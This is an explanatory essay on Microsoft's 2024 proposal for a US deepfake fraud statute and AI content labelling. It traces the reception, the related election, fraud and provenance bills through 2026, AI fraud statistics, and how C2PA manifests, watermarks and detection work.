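# Microsoft's July 2024 call for a US deepfake fraud statute

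## What Microsoft asked for in July 2024 and how it was received

On 30 July 2024 Microsoft published *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, a white paper of about fifty pages for US lawmakers. Its most prominent request was a "deepfake fraud statute", a stand-alone federal law against using AI-made media to cheat people. Microsoft also wanted Congress to make AI companies label what their systems produce, and it wanted federal and state laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) to cover AI-made content. NCII means sexual or nude images, real or AI-made, created or shared without the consent of the person shown.

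A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video made or altered with AI that passes for a genuine record of a person or event. The word dates from 2017. Microsoft also uses a wider term, "synthetic content", for anything made or altered with AI, whether or not it deceives anyone. That term covers a cartoon from an image generator as well as a deepfake such as a cloned voice of a grandson asking for bail money.

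Several authorities in the United States can act against such material. States write most of the criminal law, and Congress adds federal crimes where conduct crosses state lines or touches a federal interest. Public prosecutors bring criminal cases and can seek prison, but they must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Civil cases require less proof and end in payments or court orders. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, can bring civil cases, as can state attorneys general and, where a statute allows it, victims. One deepfake can lead to more than one kind of action. After a political consultant arranged calls to New Hampshire voters in a cloned voice of President Biden, state prosecutors brought criminal charges and the Federal Communications Commission proposed a fine. Congress can also displace state law on the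 same subject (preemption), so a federal deepfake law could displace state ones.

### The white paper

Microsoft said it wanted "to encourage faster action" by policymakers, civil society and the technology industry. It divided the harm into fraud, synthetic child sexual abuse material, election deception and synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery, and gave an example of each. In Hong Kong in January 2024, an employee joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, followed their instructions and cost the employer $25 million. The example of child sexual abuse material is the first federal prosecution over images made entirely with AI. In Slovakia, two days before the 2023 election, an audio clip spread in which a leading candidate, Michal Šimečka, seemed to boast of rigging the vote. Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, learned of a fake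 sexual video of herself from a stranger's message shortly before the 2022 election there.

The statistics are weaker evidence than these cases. Americans lost $2.7 billion to impostor scams in 2023, but that figure covers all impostor scams, with or without AI. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child abuse material, received 36 million reports that year, of which 4,700, or about one in 7,700, concerned AI-made material. Microsoft itself allows that the Hong Kong case may not be typical, and notes that the European Parliament, French and British elections of mid-2024 brought no surge of deceptive fakes. It relies instead on where the problem is heading, since convincing fakes have become easy to make and people are bad at spotting them. In one study that Microsoft cites, adults had only a 46% chance of recognising a deepfake video as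 fake.

The recommendations fall under three "pillars": protecting content authenticity, detecting and responding to abusive deepfakes, and promoting public awareness and education. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote the foreword and also put it on the company's blog, as *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*. There Smith singled out three ideas that might have "an outsized impact":

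1. Congress should enact a federal deepfake fraud statute, so that law enforcement officials, including state attorneys general, have a separate legal basis for prosecuting AI-generated fraud and scams.
2. Congress should require providers of AI systems to label synthetic content with "state-of-the-art provenance tooling", meaning technology that attaches a record of origin to a media file.
3. Federal and state laws on child sexual exploitation and NCII should cover AI-generated content, with penalties for creating it and for distributing it.

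Smith wrote that "these are not necessarily new ideas," which was true for labelling and sexual imagery. Microsoft could endorse two bills on intimate images and a section of the Senate's intelligence authorization bill against stripping provenance data from AI content. For the fraud statute, it acknowledged that no legislation was pending "in this precise area" and offered a 2010 law against faked caller ID as a template.

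Microsoft also asked for a federally funded research programme on synthetic media, annual federal best practices and public education campaigns. It wanted the law to require providers to tell users when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that would be obvious.

### The first reactions

The paper came out in an election year. In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, Microsoft and nineteen other companies had announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections, which made eight voluntary commitments on detecting and responding to deepfakes of candidates and election officials. Days before the paper appeared, Elon Musk reposted a video on X, which he owns, in which a cloned voice of Vice President Kamala Harris disparaged her own qualifications. Biometric Update's *Microsoft calls for AI deepfake fraud to be made illegal* treated the video as part of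 the wave of deepfakes that prompted Microsoft to act, though Microsoft must already have been working on a paper of that length.

The coincidence made it less clear what Microsoft was asking for. Fast Company Middle East's *Microsoft calls for new laws on AI-generated deepfakes* cited the Harris video as an example of AI fraud and described the proposal as a ban on using AI to impersonate someone. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pushes US Lawmakers to Crack Down on Deepfakes* (2024) described a comprehensive law against deepfakes that interfere in elections or maliciously target individuals. The offence Microsoft outlined required both impersonation and an intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. Fast Company Middle East did identify the real dispute. Some technology lobbyists held that existing fraud laws already covered the problem, and Microsoft disagreed.

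Microsoft also had a credibility problem that summer. The Washington Times (2024) contrasted the request with the company's record of protecting its own customers. Hackers linked to China had got into the email of its government clients in 2023, and hackers linked to Russia had targeted its executives. The newspaper also cited the July outage that knocked out millions of Windows computers, although an update from a different company, CrowdStrike, caused it. At a House hearing in June, Representative Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, had told Smith, "I just don't trust a word you're saying to me." Gimenez was talking about Chinese influence on Microsoft's work, and a company with poor security can still be right about fraud law. But the statute needed a member of Congress to take it up, and the newspaper guessed that Microsoft's failures would make some lawmakers less willing to take its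 advice.

The clearest support came from Steve Kelly, chief trust officer of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works between technologists and policymakers. In *Why I support Microsoft's call on Protecting the Public*, Kelly (2024) drew on earlier work as an FBI agent on child exploitation and identity crime. Kelly backed criminal penalties for NCII without reservation. Kelly also favoured efforts to deter deepfakes used for financial fraud and other schemes, but did not specifically address the stand-alone fraud statute. Kelly cautioned that a new criminal statute would not deter anyone unless it was enforced, and that public budgets for investigators and prosecutors are tight.

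Derek Leben, who teaches business ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a more mixed verdict in Digiday's *Microsoft report highlights AI efforts around election misinformation and harmful deepfakes*. He thought Microsoft was right to push for regulation, but warned that focusing on government and users could distract from companies' own responsibilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, had just published recommendations that put the burden on companies. Biometric Update reported that the group wanted AI developers' usage policies to prohibit generating realistic images, video and audio of political figures, and wanted developers to have enough staff to enforce those policies. The recommendations were not a reply to Microsoft, but developers could adopt them without an act of Congress.

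In his blog post, Smith had described AARP, the large membership organisation for older Americans, as deeply involved in the discussion. AARP later backed a different measure, a bill by Senators Jon Husted and Raphael Warnock meant to help the financial industry and its regulators understand and counter AI-related threats. That bill focuses on knowledge and cooperation rather than creating a new crime.

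### The Senate testimony and the European versions

Smith took the request to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 September 2024, in written testimony titled *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries* (2024). The fraud statute and the labelling duty came first and second, in the same words as in July. The third idea, which in July had dealt with child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, was now the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which suited a hearing on foreign interference. The evidence in the testimony did not make that bill look urgent. Smith reported that AI had so far proved "less impactful than many had feared" as a means of interfering in that year's elections, but warned that this could change in the 48 days left before the election.

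The senators showed little interest in the fraud statute. *Foreign Threats to Elections in 2024* (2024), a summary of the hearing by the government-relations firm Tiber Creek Group, lists their questions to Smith and executives of Alphabet and Meta about Russian fake news sites, watermarks, TikTok's ownership, fact-checkers and threats to election workers, but none about a deepfake fraud law.

Microsoft later adapted the paper for other governments. The British version, also titled *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, keeps the American three-pillar structure. According to The Decoder's *Fight against AI crime*, Microsoft again asked for provenance labels, notice to users and new laws against fraudulent AI representations in elections. Hugh Milward, the company's vice president for external affairs in Britain, called for a "technological, legal and partnership approach"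 in Microsoft's *How to tackle the abuse of generative AI*.

In March 2025, Microsoft followed with *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI Generated Content across the EU* (2025) and a *Letter to the European Commission and European Parliament on Protecting the Public* (2025). Their emphasis is different because the EU had already legislated. Microsoft offers to discuss how to implement the laws of the 2019–2024 term in an "effective and proportionate way", and says that criminal and other laws still need modernising.

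### The election bill and the Federal Election Commission

The white paper listed elections as one of four harms, but none of Smith's three headline requests in July was about elections. The paper's two recommendations on elections appeared further inside.

Microsoft urged Congress to pass the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), a Senate bill by Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Chris Coons and Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins. Microsoft described it as a ban on using AI to generate materially deceptive content that falsely depicts federal candidates in political ads, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms. The bill's long title instead describes a ban on distributing such media, a difference that matters for someone who shares a fake made by another person.

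Microsoft's other request went to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law. Existing law forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting other candidates or parties. In July 2023, the advocacy group Public Citizen had petitioned for a rule applying that ban to deliberately false AI-generated content in campaign communications. According to the FEC's notice of the petition, the rule would have exempted ads that clearly and conspicuously disclosed that their content was AI-generated. Microsoft supported the effort and urged the Commission to issue guidance promptly.

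Both proposals face a free-speech objection. The First Amendment protects political speech most strongly, and a statement does not lose that protection merely by being false, so a ban has to separate punishable deception from exaggeration, mockery and error. Parody is especially hard to classify. Leben told Digiday that it depends largely on its maker's intentions, and that a clip made as a joke can then spread as misinformation, as the Harris video did. An exception for parody protects the person who made the joke more reliably than the person who reposts it without comment, and a ban on distribution applies to both. At the September hearing, Senator Tom Cotton asked who distinguishes harmless content from disinformation, according to Tiber Creek Group. Nick Clegg of Meta had said only that "playful" uses of AI differ from "egregious" ones. Microsoft's answer was to recommend that state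 laws contain First Amendment exceptions, and to accept a disclosure requirement as an alternative to prohibition.

Others object to singling out AI at all. Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argue that a narrow definition lets a deceiver produce the same lie with another tool, while a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. Smith's testimony contains good evidence for their argument. A Russian group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-1516 staged a video of supposed Harris supporters assaulting a supporter of Donald Trump, and it drew at least five million impressions. A law confined to AI-generated media would not cover that video, because people acted out the scene.

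In *REG 2023-02* (2024), the Institute for Free Speech had asked the FEC to deny the petition, arguing that the rule would overreach. The FEC decided its part of the matter first. On 19 September 2024, it voted not to open a rulemaking and adopted an interpretive rule on how its existing regulations apply, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* quotes the Commission's reasoning that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is "technology neutral" and already covers AI-assisted media.

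The FEC adopted the interpretive rule 5–1, but such a rule does not have the force of law, according to the AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, a note from the political consultants' trade association. Two commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard, called it an important bipartisan step in their *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. Public Citizen had already condemned the draft in *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*. The guidance Microsoft had asked for came less than seven weeks before the election, and Smith welcomed the agreement in the testimony a day before the formal vote. The guidance changed little, because the provision in Public Citizen's petition restrains only candidates and their agents, while anonymous accounts, foreign governments and private citizens with large followings can also make or spread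 fakes.

The Senate bill has not become law, so no court has been able to test it. In 2024 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, announced in the Congressional Record that Klobuchar would ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The sponsors, now with Senator Michael Bennet, reintroduced the bill on 31 March 2025 as the U.S. Senate's *S. 1213* (2025), and it was referred to the Rules Committee. In mid-2026 LegiScan's page on the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025) still listed that referral as the bill's latest action. In July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna revived a different bill, the AI Ads Act. According to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026), it would add AI content to the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation and drop the requirement that the misrepresentation concern something "damaging" to another candidate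 or party.

The states moved faster, and 31 of them had election deepfake laws by the November 2026 midterms, according to the count that Gardner and Cleland cite. In July, Schiff warned that fraudulent AI advertising had "already proliferated in races across the country", IANS reported. He was arguing for a bill he sponsored and gave no figures on how common such ads were.

Election officials had come to worry more about fake evidence for election-night conspiracy theories than about fake candidate ads, according to Gardner and Cleland. Los Angeles County's registrar reported that people had used AI to manipulate public footage of ballot counting during California's June primary. Such a video need not show a candidate, and the Senate bill covers only media relating to candidates.

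## A separate federal crime of deepfake fraud

Microsoft described its proposed fraud statute in only about a page of the white paper and defined the offence in a single clause. It modelled the statute on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2010, which makes it a crime to transmit "misleading or inaccurate caller identification information" with intent to "defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". The new statute would prohibit "the knowing transmission of synthetic content" with the same intent.

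The 2010 Act applies only if the transmitted information is itself misleading, but synthetic content, as Microsoft defines it, need not deceive anyone. Microsoft's suggested wording would therefore cover a swindler who used AI only to correct the grammar of an email. "Cause harm" is also broad, and could cover an AI-made cartoon meant to damage a politician's reputation. Microsoft called the 2010 Act an "imperfect template" and offered its own wording as an example, so Congress could fix both problems when drafting the statute.

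Microsoft wanted the statute to provide for criminal penalties, civil seizure and forfeiture, and court orders to stop the conduct. It argued that this range of remedies would let the authorities match their response to the seriousness of the violation. The Justice Department would prosecute, and the FTC or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would bring civil cases. State attorneys general could also use the federal law, but the federal government would have the right to intervene. States could still pass their own laws against fraudulent synthetic content.

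The FCC has already used the 2010 Act against one well-known deepfake. In September 2024 it fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the cloned Biden calls in New Hampshire, $6 million for disguising the number they came from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the state criminal charges in June 2025. The federal fine depended on the false number, so a scammer who uses a cloned voice without tampering with the caller ID does not break the Act.

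### What agencies could do without Congress

Microsoft also listed steps that federal agencies could take under existing law. The Sentencing Commission could add the use of synthetic content to the factors that raise the recommended sentence for fraud. The Deputy Attorney General could tell federal prosecutors to prioritize fraud cases involving synthetic content. Lisa Monaco, who then held the post, had already announced in February 2024 that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI made a crime significantly more dangerous.

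The FTC could send businesses "Notices of Penalty Offenses", which inform them that it has already found a practice unfair or deceptive. A business that continues the practice after receiving a notice risks substantial civil penalties. This should work better on established companies than on anonymous scammers, because the FTC would not know where to send the scammers a notice.

Microsoft also saw a gap in the FTC's March 2024 impersonation rule, which bans posing as a business or one of its officers. The rule covers a scammer who pretends to be a company's chief financial officer, but not one who pretends to be the victim's grandson. The FTC had proposed in February 2024 to extend the rule to impersonation of individuals. It apparently had not done so by December 2025, when Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito introduced a bill to ban the fraudulent copying of any person's voice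 or image. The Office of Sen. Capito's *Capito, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* still describes the FTC's rule as a ban on impersonating government or business officials.

In February 2024, five months before Microsoft's call, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal robocall law, so callers generally need consent to use them. The FTC has been slower on AI generally. In June 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market advocacy group, complained that the agency was more than two months late with a policy statement on how consumer protection law applies to AI.

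### The AI Fraud Accountability Act

On 4 March 2026, nineteen months after the white paper, Senators Tim Sheehy (Republican) and Lisa Blunt Rochester (Democrat) introduced the bill closest to Microsoft's request. Representatives Vern Buchanan and Darren Soto introduced the House companion, the *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026), the same day. *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (Office of Sen. Lisa Blunt Rochester, 2026) quotes Smith as saying, "We strongly support this legislation." AARP, the National Consumers League and the Bank Policy Institute also supported the bill.

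The Senate text, the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), would make it a crime to "falsely pose" as someone in a digital impersonation with intent to defraud. A digital impersonation is an audio or visual depiction of a person that a reasonable person, viewing or hearing it as a whole, could not tell from a genuine one. The person depicted may be real or imaginary. The definition covers depictions made with AI, other software or "any other computer-generated or technological means", so a scammer could not avoid it by using an older editing tool.

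The offender must also pose as that person "in a manner intended to be taken as genuine", which excludes comedians who announce their imitations. Finally, the offender must intend to defraud someone of "any money, paper, document, or thing of value". Nobody has to lose anything, so a caller who meets these conditions commits the crime even if the target hangs up.

The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Threatening to commit the offence in order to intimidate, coerce or extort carries the same penalty. On conviction for the offence itself, the court must order forfeiture of the proceeds and of personal property used in the crime, such as a laptop. The three-year maximum and the list of things a victim might lose both match those for the federal crime of impersonating a federal official, which may explain why the sentence is so low for a fraud offence.

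The bill would give US courts jurisdiction over offences committed abroad. The FTC would have to list the ten foreign countries where the most violations against people in the United States originate, and could then make cooperation agreements with them. The Attorney General would review existing agreements with foreign police. A working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology would recommend ways to detect and trace digital impersonations.

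The FTC would enforce a matching civil ban and could treat a violation as a breach of one of its own rules. It could then seek civil penalties for a first violation, without the earlier decision and proof of knowledge that a Notice of Penalty Offenses requires.

Companies that merely carry a fake have a defence, because the bill extends to the new crime a Communications Act provision protecting those who only provide access or connection to a network they do not control. A telephone company would qualify. A voice-cloning service creates content, so it would probably have to rely on its lack of intent to defraud. The bill does not extend the Communications Act defence to the civil ban, but that ban also requires intent to defraud.

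Under the last clause, nothing in the Act restricts parody, satire, journalism or other rights under the First Amendment. Congress could not take those rights away by statute anyway. The intent requirement protects speakers more than this clause does, because it exempts people who do not try to cheat anyone.

The bill is narrower than Microsoft's wording because it leaves out written text and the intent to "cause harm". That makes it easier to defend under the First Amendment. The bill also gives no role to state attorneys general, which is a large omission because Smith had singled them out in the original request. They could still sue under their own states' laws.

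### Six cases

The new offence would probably not cover a deepfake call between two foreign places, even with the bill's clause on offences abroad, though it would cover the same call from abroad to an employee in Chicago. The bill applies to "interstate or foreign communications", and the Communications Act defines a foreign communication as one between the United States and another country. This limit could exclude frauds like the $25 million Hong Kong video call, which otherwise seems to fit the offence well because the fakes fooled someone who worked with the people they imitated.

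Microsoft's wording would cover an AI-written phishing email, which tricks the reader into handing over a password or a payment, but the bill would not because the email contains no audio or visual depiction.

The realism test is most awkward for crude fakes, because it excludes some frauds on the people the sponsors most want to protect. If a scammer plays a poor voice clone to an 85-year-old with bad hearing, who believes it and sends money, the scammer has not committed this crime, because a reasonable person would have noticed the fake. A prosecutor would have to use ordinary fraud law, which has no realism test.

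The words "imaginary individual" extend the proposed crime to an invented bank employee whose face or voice is AI-generated, but not to a human caller who uses their own voice and a false name. It is odd to treat two callers telling the same lie differently, but any law specific to synthetic media has to draw a line somewhere.

The proposed crime would not cover a parody if its maker does not try to obtain anything by deception. It also would not cover a disabled person who speaks through a synthetic voice, even one cloned from recordings of their own speech, because they are not posing as anyone else. The Klobuchar–Capito bill, however, might require such a speaker to disclose the use of AI at the start of a call. Its disclosure rule would apply to anyone whose call "uses artificial intelligence to emulate a human being", with no exception for assistive use.

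### Two bills that take other routes

That bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act* (2025), relies mainly on civil enforcement by the FTC. It would put the ban on impersonating governments and businesses into statute, add a ban on copying any individual's image or voice with intent to defraud, and extend telemarketing law to text messages and video calls. It would also make people liable for giving "substantial assistance" to a scammer when they know, or should reasonably know, what the scammer is doing. The AI Fraud Accountability Act has no equivalent provision, so a voice-cloning company that ignored clear signs of fraud would face greater legal risk under the Klobuchar–Capito bill, although that bill creates no new prison sentence.

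The *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn, would raise penalties for existing crimes when the offender had "the assistance of artificial intelligence". It does not define assistance, so an AI-written phishing email would count. AI-assisted wire fraud could bring a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. For bank fraud, the maximums would be $2 million and 30 years.

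Those prison terms already apply to wire fraud and bank fraud. Only the fines would increase, and general federal law already lets a court fine a fraudster twice the gain or the loss. The drafting could even backfire, because wire fraud that affects a bank can now bring up to 30 years in prison, and a defendant could argue that the new AI provision lowers that maximum to 20.

| | Main change | Content covered | Longest prison term | Enforcers |
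|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's proposal | New crime with civil remedies | Any synthetic content | Not specified | Justice Department, FTC or FCC, state attorneys general |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act | New crime and civil ban | Realistic audio or visual depictions of a person | 3 years | Justice Department, FTC |
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Higher fines for existing crimes | Anything done with AI assistance | 20 years for wire fraud, 30 for bank fraud | Justice Department |
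| AI Scam Prevention Act | Civil bans and disclosure duties | Copied voices and images, official and business impersonation, AI calls and texts | None added | Mainly the FTC |

### Whether existing law is enough

The main objection to a new crime is that the wire fraud statute already covers deepfake fraud. The statute sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for using electronic communications across state or national borders in a scheme to get money or property by false pretences. Using a cloned voice to ask for bail money is a false pretence, whatever software produced the voice. Prosecutors have already applied the statute to synthetic content. In September 2024 they charged a musician, Michael Smith, with wire fraud over a scheme that used bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collect royalties.

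A separate crime would add little to existing law. A prosecutor with a good deepfake case could seek up to 20 years for wire fraud, but only three under Lieu and Dunn's bill, which would also require proof that the fake was realistic. The bill would cover slightly more, because courts limit wire fraud to schemes for money or property, while the bill includes schemes for a "document" or other "thing of value". It cites a July 2025 case in which someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in calls to foreign ministers and US officials, apparently to obtain sensitive information and access to accounts. A scheme for information alone might fall outside wire fraud, though impersonating a federal official is already a crime.

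The objection's second premise is that many offenders are abroad. The sponsors evidently agree, since they asked for a list of ten countries. With jurisdiction over a foreign offender, prosecutors can bring an indictment, but they still depend on the police where the offender lives to make an arrest. The cooperation agreements could help more than the criminal clause if the governments concerned want to cooperate.

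The third premise is that the hard part is catching offenders. Microsoft supported this in its paper, writing that financial scams were "overwhelming police and prosecutors" even before and without AI. The FBI now averages a few thousand internet crime complaints a day. Kelly had raised the same concern in 2024. Two separate Microsoft proposals address this problem directly. The company called for federal grants to train police to investigate synthetic content fraud, and for partnerships modelled on its Digital Crimes Unit, which gathers evidence on criminal networks and goes to court to disrupt them.

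Supporters reply that fraud law is out of date. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, said that "existing fraud laws were not designed for a world" in which anyone with a laptop can clone a voice within minutes, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Vern Buchanan. That is true, but the group did not identify a deepfake fraud that current law fails to cover. Nils Mueller of the Global Anti-Scam Alliance gave a better reason in the same release when he said the bill would provide "cross-border tools" against criminals outside the United States. Microsoft conceded in 2024 that Congress could revise the existing fraud statutes instead, but preferred a new one because it could combine civil and criminal provisions.

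The case for civil enforcement is stronger than the case for a new crime. The FTC needs less proof than a criminal prosecutor, and its current rule doesn't cover impersonation of private individuals. Congress could close that gap without creating a crime, as Klobuchar and Capito propose.

### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI published its first separate figures on AI-related internet crime in April 2026. It received 22,364 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). That was about 4% of the $20.877 billion lost to all internet crime. The average loss per AI-related complaint was roughly $40,000, about twice the average for all complaints.

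The true share could well be higher, because the FBI counted only complaints that referred to AI, and a victim who never realises that a voice was cloned will not mention it. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the bureau itself said the number might be too low. But not all of the $893 million involved deepfakes. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of it, and these can use a fake video of a celebrity or a chatbot that writes persuasive messages. The AI Fraud Accountability Act would cover only the fake video.

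Politicians and journalists often cite much larger numbers. AARP says Americans aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion in 2025, about 60% more than in 2024, but that figure covers all internet crime reported to the FBI, with or without AI. A summary line for IANS's *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026), a report on a July 2026 Senate hearing, attributed the $7.7 billion to deepfake and voice-cloning scams. The AI-related total for victims of all ages was less than an eighth of that.

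The FTC's total for losses to impostor scams, which rose to $2.95 billion in 2024, does not separate scams that use AI from other scams. Neither does the 2023 figure that Microsoft cited. The Klobuchar–Capito bill would require the FTC to report each year on the number and types of scams that use AI.

The individual cases are still alarming. At the July hearing, Deborah Del Mastro described a call in which scammers used a clone of her daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping. "It was absolutely her voice," she said. A surgeon told the senators about a deepfake video that used the surgeon's likeness to endorse a fake product. Both schemes would fall under the proposed offence, but they already appear to qualify as wire fraud.

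### The bills in late 2026

Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed all three bills as "Introduced" on 3 August. The AI Fraud Accountability Act has a particularly long route through the House because leaders referred it to four committees. In September, Broadband Breakfast's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. No report of further action on the three fraud bills had appeared by early December. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

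Congress has made more progress on planning a response to AI fraud than on setting penalties for it. In May the House Financial Services Committee approved several anti-fraud bills, including one that would direct federal agencies to write a strategy on AI-powered fraud in financial institutions, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026). Lawmakers can agree on a strategy more easily because they don't have to decide whether the conduct is already illegal.

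In the meantime, state law matters more, and the main federal preemption plan would preserve most of it. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would displace state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would preserve generally applicable laws and laws on the use or deployment of AI, and the preemption would expire after three years, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office. A state law against deepfake fraud should survive because it regulates use, but a law requiring developers to train voice models to refuse certain requests might be preempted.

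The draft also includes "fraud deterrence" provisions from earlier bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), so some federal fraud measure could pass as part of a larger package. Other bills treat state laws differently. The NO FAKES Act, which concerns rights in a person's voice and likeness, would preempt state laws on digital replicas except for causes of action that existed on 2 January 2025. The AI Fraud Accountability Act has no general preemption clause, so states could keep their own deepfake fraud laws and pass new ones.

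## A legal duty to label AI-made media

The labelling duty that Microsoft requested would take effect when an AI system produces a file. The system would attach provenance metadata, which records the file's origin and edits. A fraud statute, by contrast, applies only after someone has tried to cheat.

### How a provenance record works

The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that Microsoft co-founded in 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic. An image generator that uses this format creates a record, called a manifest, of which system made the picture and when. The manifest also includes a hash of the file, a short code that would be different if the picture were changed. The generator then signs the manifest with its developer's digital key, much as a secure website proves its identity to a browser.

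If the user darkens the sky in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed entry for the change. When the user posts the picture, the platform's software can read the manifest and display an AI label, or discard the manifest while compressing the file. Anyone who gets a copy with the manifest intact can check it with a free tool, which verifies the signatures and compares the hash with the file.

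A valid signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the picture shows a real event. Someone could photograph the fake flood on a good screen with a camera that signs its images, and the record would correctly state that a camera took the picture. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a technical critique of C2PA, also points out that the tamper check ignores any part of the file inside an "exclusion range", and that C2PA's advocates have sometimes overstated what the technology delivers.

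A missing manifest does not show whether an image is real or AI-made. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove manifests, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and the first consumer camera to add them, a Leica, came out only in October 2023. A checking tool would find no manifest in either an old phone photo of a real flood or a screenshot of a fake flood photo.

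A watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels or sound, so it can survive a screenshot. If a checker finds Google's SynthID watermark in the flood picture, a system that uses SynthID probably made or altered it. But people can damage watermarks, and many generators use a different one or none. With fingerprinting, a company stores a compact description of the picture in a database and leaves the file unchanged. The company can later recognise copies, even slightly changed ones, but it can't identify a picture that nobody has registered.

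Detection software looks for traces of AI in the finished file, so it works without the creator's cooperation. However, it only estimates whether the file is AI-made, and it can mistake a real photo for a fake. YouTube seems to accept that its detection system can be wrong. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, report that creators can remove labels applied by YouTube's new detection system, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

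In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) evaluated signed provenance, watermarks and fingerprints. According to Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026), they concluded that no single technology can reliably distinguish AI-made media from authentic media, and that relying more heavily on any one of them could mislead the public. Microsoft's 2024 white paper had already warned that one approach would not be enough.

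### What Microsoft asked Congress to require

Microsoft argues for a legal duty to label AI-made media, although in the passage's heading it asks policymakers only to "examine" such a requirement. Providers would have to label the sophisticated audio and visual content their systems create, but not text. They would have to use state-of-the-art tools as far as technically feasible, with allowance for cost and the limits of each medium. Congress would refer to industry standards in general, without prescribing C2PA or any other specific standard.

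People and organisations could redact personal information from the record and keep only the part showing whether a camera or an AI system produced the file. Microsoft also wanted the law to protect the identities of journalists and whistleblowers and to let researchers test how robust the systems are.

Microsoft paired the labelling duty with a ban on stripping or tampering with provenance metadata, which it compared to the law against removing a car's identification number. The ban would cover only "intentionally deceptive" conduct, so a platform that deletes metadata automatically to make files smaller would probably not break the law. This is a serious gap in the proposal, since Microsoft itself wrote that a labelling duty is "ineffective" if platforms then strip the labels.

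Microsoft endorsed Section 511 of S. 4443, Senator Mark Warner's intelligence authorization bill, or a stand-alone version of the section. It would have penalised people who intentionally removed or tampered with the provenance metadata of AI content, but it would not have required anyone to add that metadata. Congress passed its intelligence authorization for 2025 as part of the annual defence act in December 2024, apparently without the section.

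The COPIED Act, which Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich had introduced earlier in July 2024, combined a similar ban with new federal standards. AI companies would have to let users attach provenance records. This is weaker than the duty Microsoft proposed, because a user who wants to deceive could choose not to attach one. The bill would also require companies to get the owner's consent before training AI on material that carries these records. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, and it does not appear to have left committee.

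Separately, Microsoft wanted the federal government to speed up the signing of its own photos, video and audio, so that people could recognise them as official. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had called for guidance to agencies on this, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Whether harmful fakes would carry labels

Mainstream generators already mark most of their output. In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular tools to make 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and 15 of the files carried machine-readable provenance signals. A labelling law would therefore change little for casual users of well-known tools, though it could stop companies from dropping their labels later.

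Someone planning a fraud can avoid a label by stripping the metadata, or by downloading a model and running it with the marking code switched off. Microsoft conceded that "bad faith actors may remove or fail to apply labels", but argued that signing authentic media would help because the public could give it more weight. That is a good argument for a news agency's photographs, but a much weaker one for a grandmother who gets a phone call in a cloned voice, since an ordinary call carries no provenance record. Microsoft recommended only that the government explore standards for future phones that could show provenance information in real time.

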